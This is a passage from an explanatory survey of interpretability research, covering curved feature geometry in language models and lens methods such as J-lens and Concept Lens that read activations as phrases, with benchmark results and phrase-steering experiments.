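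This grouping method separated the features for days, colours and temperatures better than grouping by direction, which had found the earlier weekday circles, but the comparison used only three features for each concept. The full search also found a surface representing how uncertain a scientific measurement is, a concept nobody had specified in advance. The researchers still consider such groupings unreliable and call for methods that learn the shapes directly.

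*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues that curves are not evidence against ordinary features, because correlated strengths alone can produce a curve, even if the features' directions are unrelated. Take two features, "cold" and "hot", at right angles to each other. As the temperature $t$ rises from 0 to 90 on some scale, let their strengths be $\cos t^\circ$ and $\sin t^\circ$. Freezing weather is at (1, 0), mild weather at about (0.71, 0.71) and hot weather at (0, 1). The points form a quarter circle, yet each is a sparse sum of two ordinary features. In the paper's examples, small sets of features reproduce the curved shapes of dates and colour codes.

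The same points can therefore support either description, and the weekday experiments do not settle which is better. When the researchers moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle. A model that scored each day by a weighted sum of two ordinary features would behave the same way, because changing the distance from the centre multiplies all the scores equally. A stronger test would change one of the two features alone and check whether the result has a consistent meaning of its own.

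Similarly, finding a Belgium feature may not show whether a model has a smooth map of the world or only separate features for countries and regions. If it has a smooth map, a sparse autoencoder could cover the map with country and region features, each active on one patch. If it has only the separate features, a probe could combine them into a map.

### Readouts that start from phrases

Another way to find what a dictionary misses is to start from words. Lens methods translate an activation into the tokens that the model seems ready to produce. The J-lens, from 2026, estimates how a small change in an inner activation $h$ affects the final layer on average:

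$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}\right].$$

Multiplying $h$ by $J$ and applying the model's usual output step ranks all tokens in its vocabulary, without needing a sparse autoencoder. But the ranking contains only single tokens, so "black" could stand for "black hole" or "black coffee".

Template Lens handles longer names with a fixed list of phrases and a direction for each. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) compare it with their own method, Concept Lens, which has no fixed list. Concept Lens takes high-ranking tokens as possible first tokens and lets the model complete them into phrases, using the original text as a guide. It then puts each phrase into a standard prompt and records the activations over an unrelated sentence about Paris that follows the phrase. It subtracts what is common to all phrases and compares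 the result with the activation it is trying to read.

The benchmark has 2,400 incomplete sentences that imply a phrase without stating it. For example, one is completed by the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", but the model should first represent "black hole". The table gives the range over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. R-lens is a variant of J-lens that works better in early layers.

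| Method | Phrase among the candidates | Phrase in the top ten | Top ten if the phrase is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template Lens, 38,400 phrases | 25.7% | 19.9–23.5% | 67.5–80.8% |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 30.1–56.4% | 23.1–46.5% | 80.2–98.8% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 43.0–75.5% | 40.3–61.9% | 81.8–95.9% |

The list of 38,400 phrases was three times as long as the standard one but contained only 25.7% of the phrases in the benchmark. When the right phrase was on the list, all three methods usually ranked it in the top ten, so most failures occurred because the list lacked the right phrase.

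Gong and colleagues also swapped the direction for one phrase with the direction for another while the model ran. With Concept Lens, the new phrase's answer entered the model's top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of cases, compared with at most 4.8% for random directions. The directions therefore affect the model's answers, although the swap often failed. A miss in the benchmark is harder to interpret, because a model may reach "event horizon" without representing "black hole" on the way.

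A sparse autoencoder's dictionary tends to leave out concepts that are rare in its training text. A fixed list can include such concepts, for example all 32 London boroughs, with one entry each. But it contains only what someone thought to put on it, and it can't grow to cover everything. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases. If only one in 10,000 of them named something, a complete list would need a million entries for two-token names alone.

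A gap in the list is also hard to notice, because the method ranks the available phrases whether or not the right one is among them. If "Astragalus" were missing, "legumes" might come first and look like a correct reading. Letting the model propose phrases reduces this problem, but only for concepts that a short phrase can express. For example, probably no one would have listed a phrase for the exact mix of mistakes that activates Claude's code error feature.
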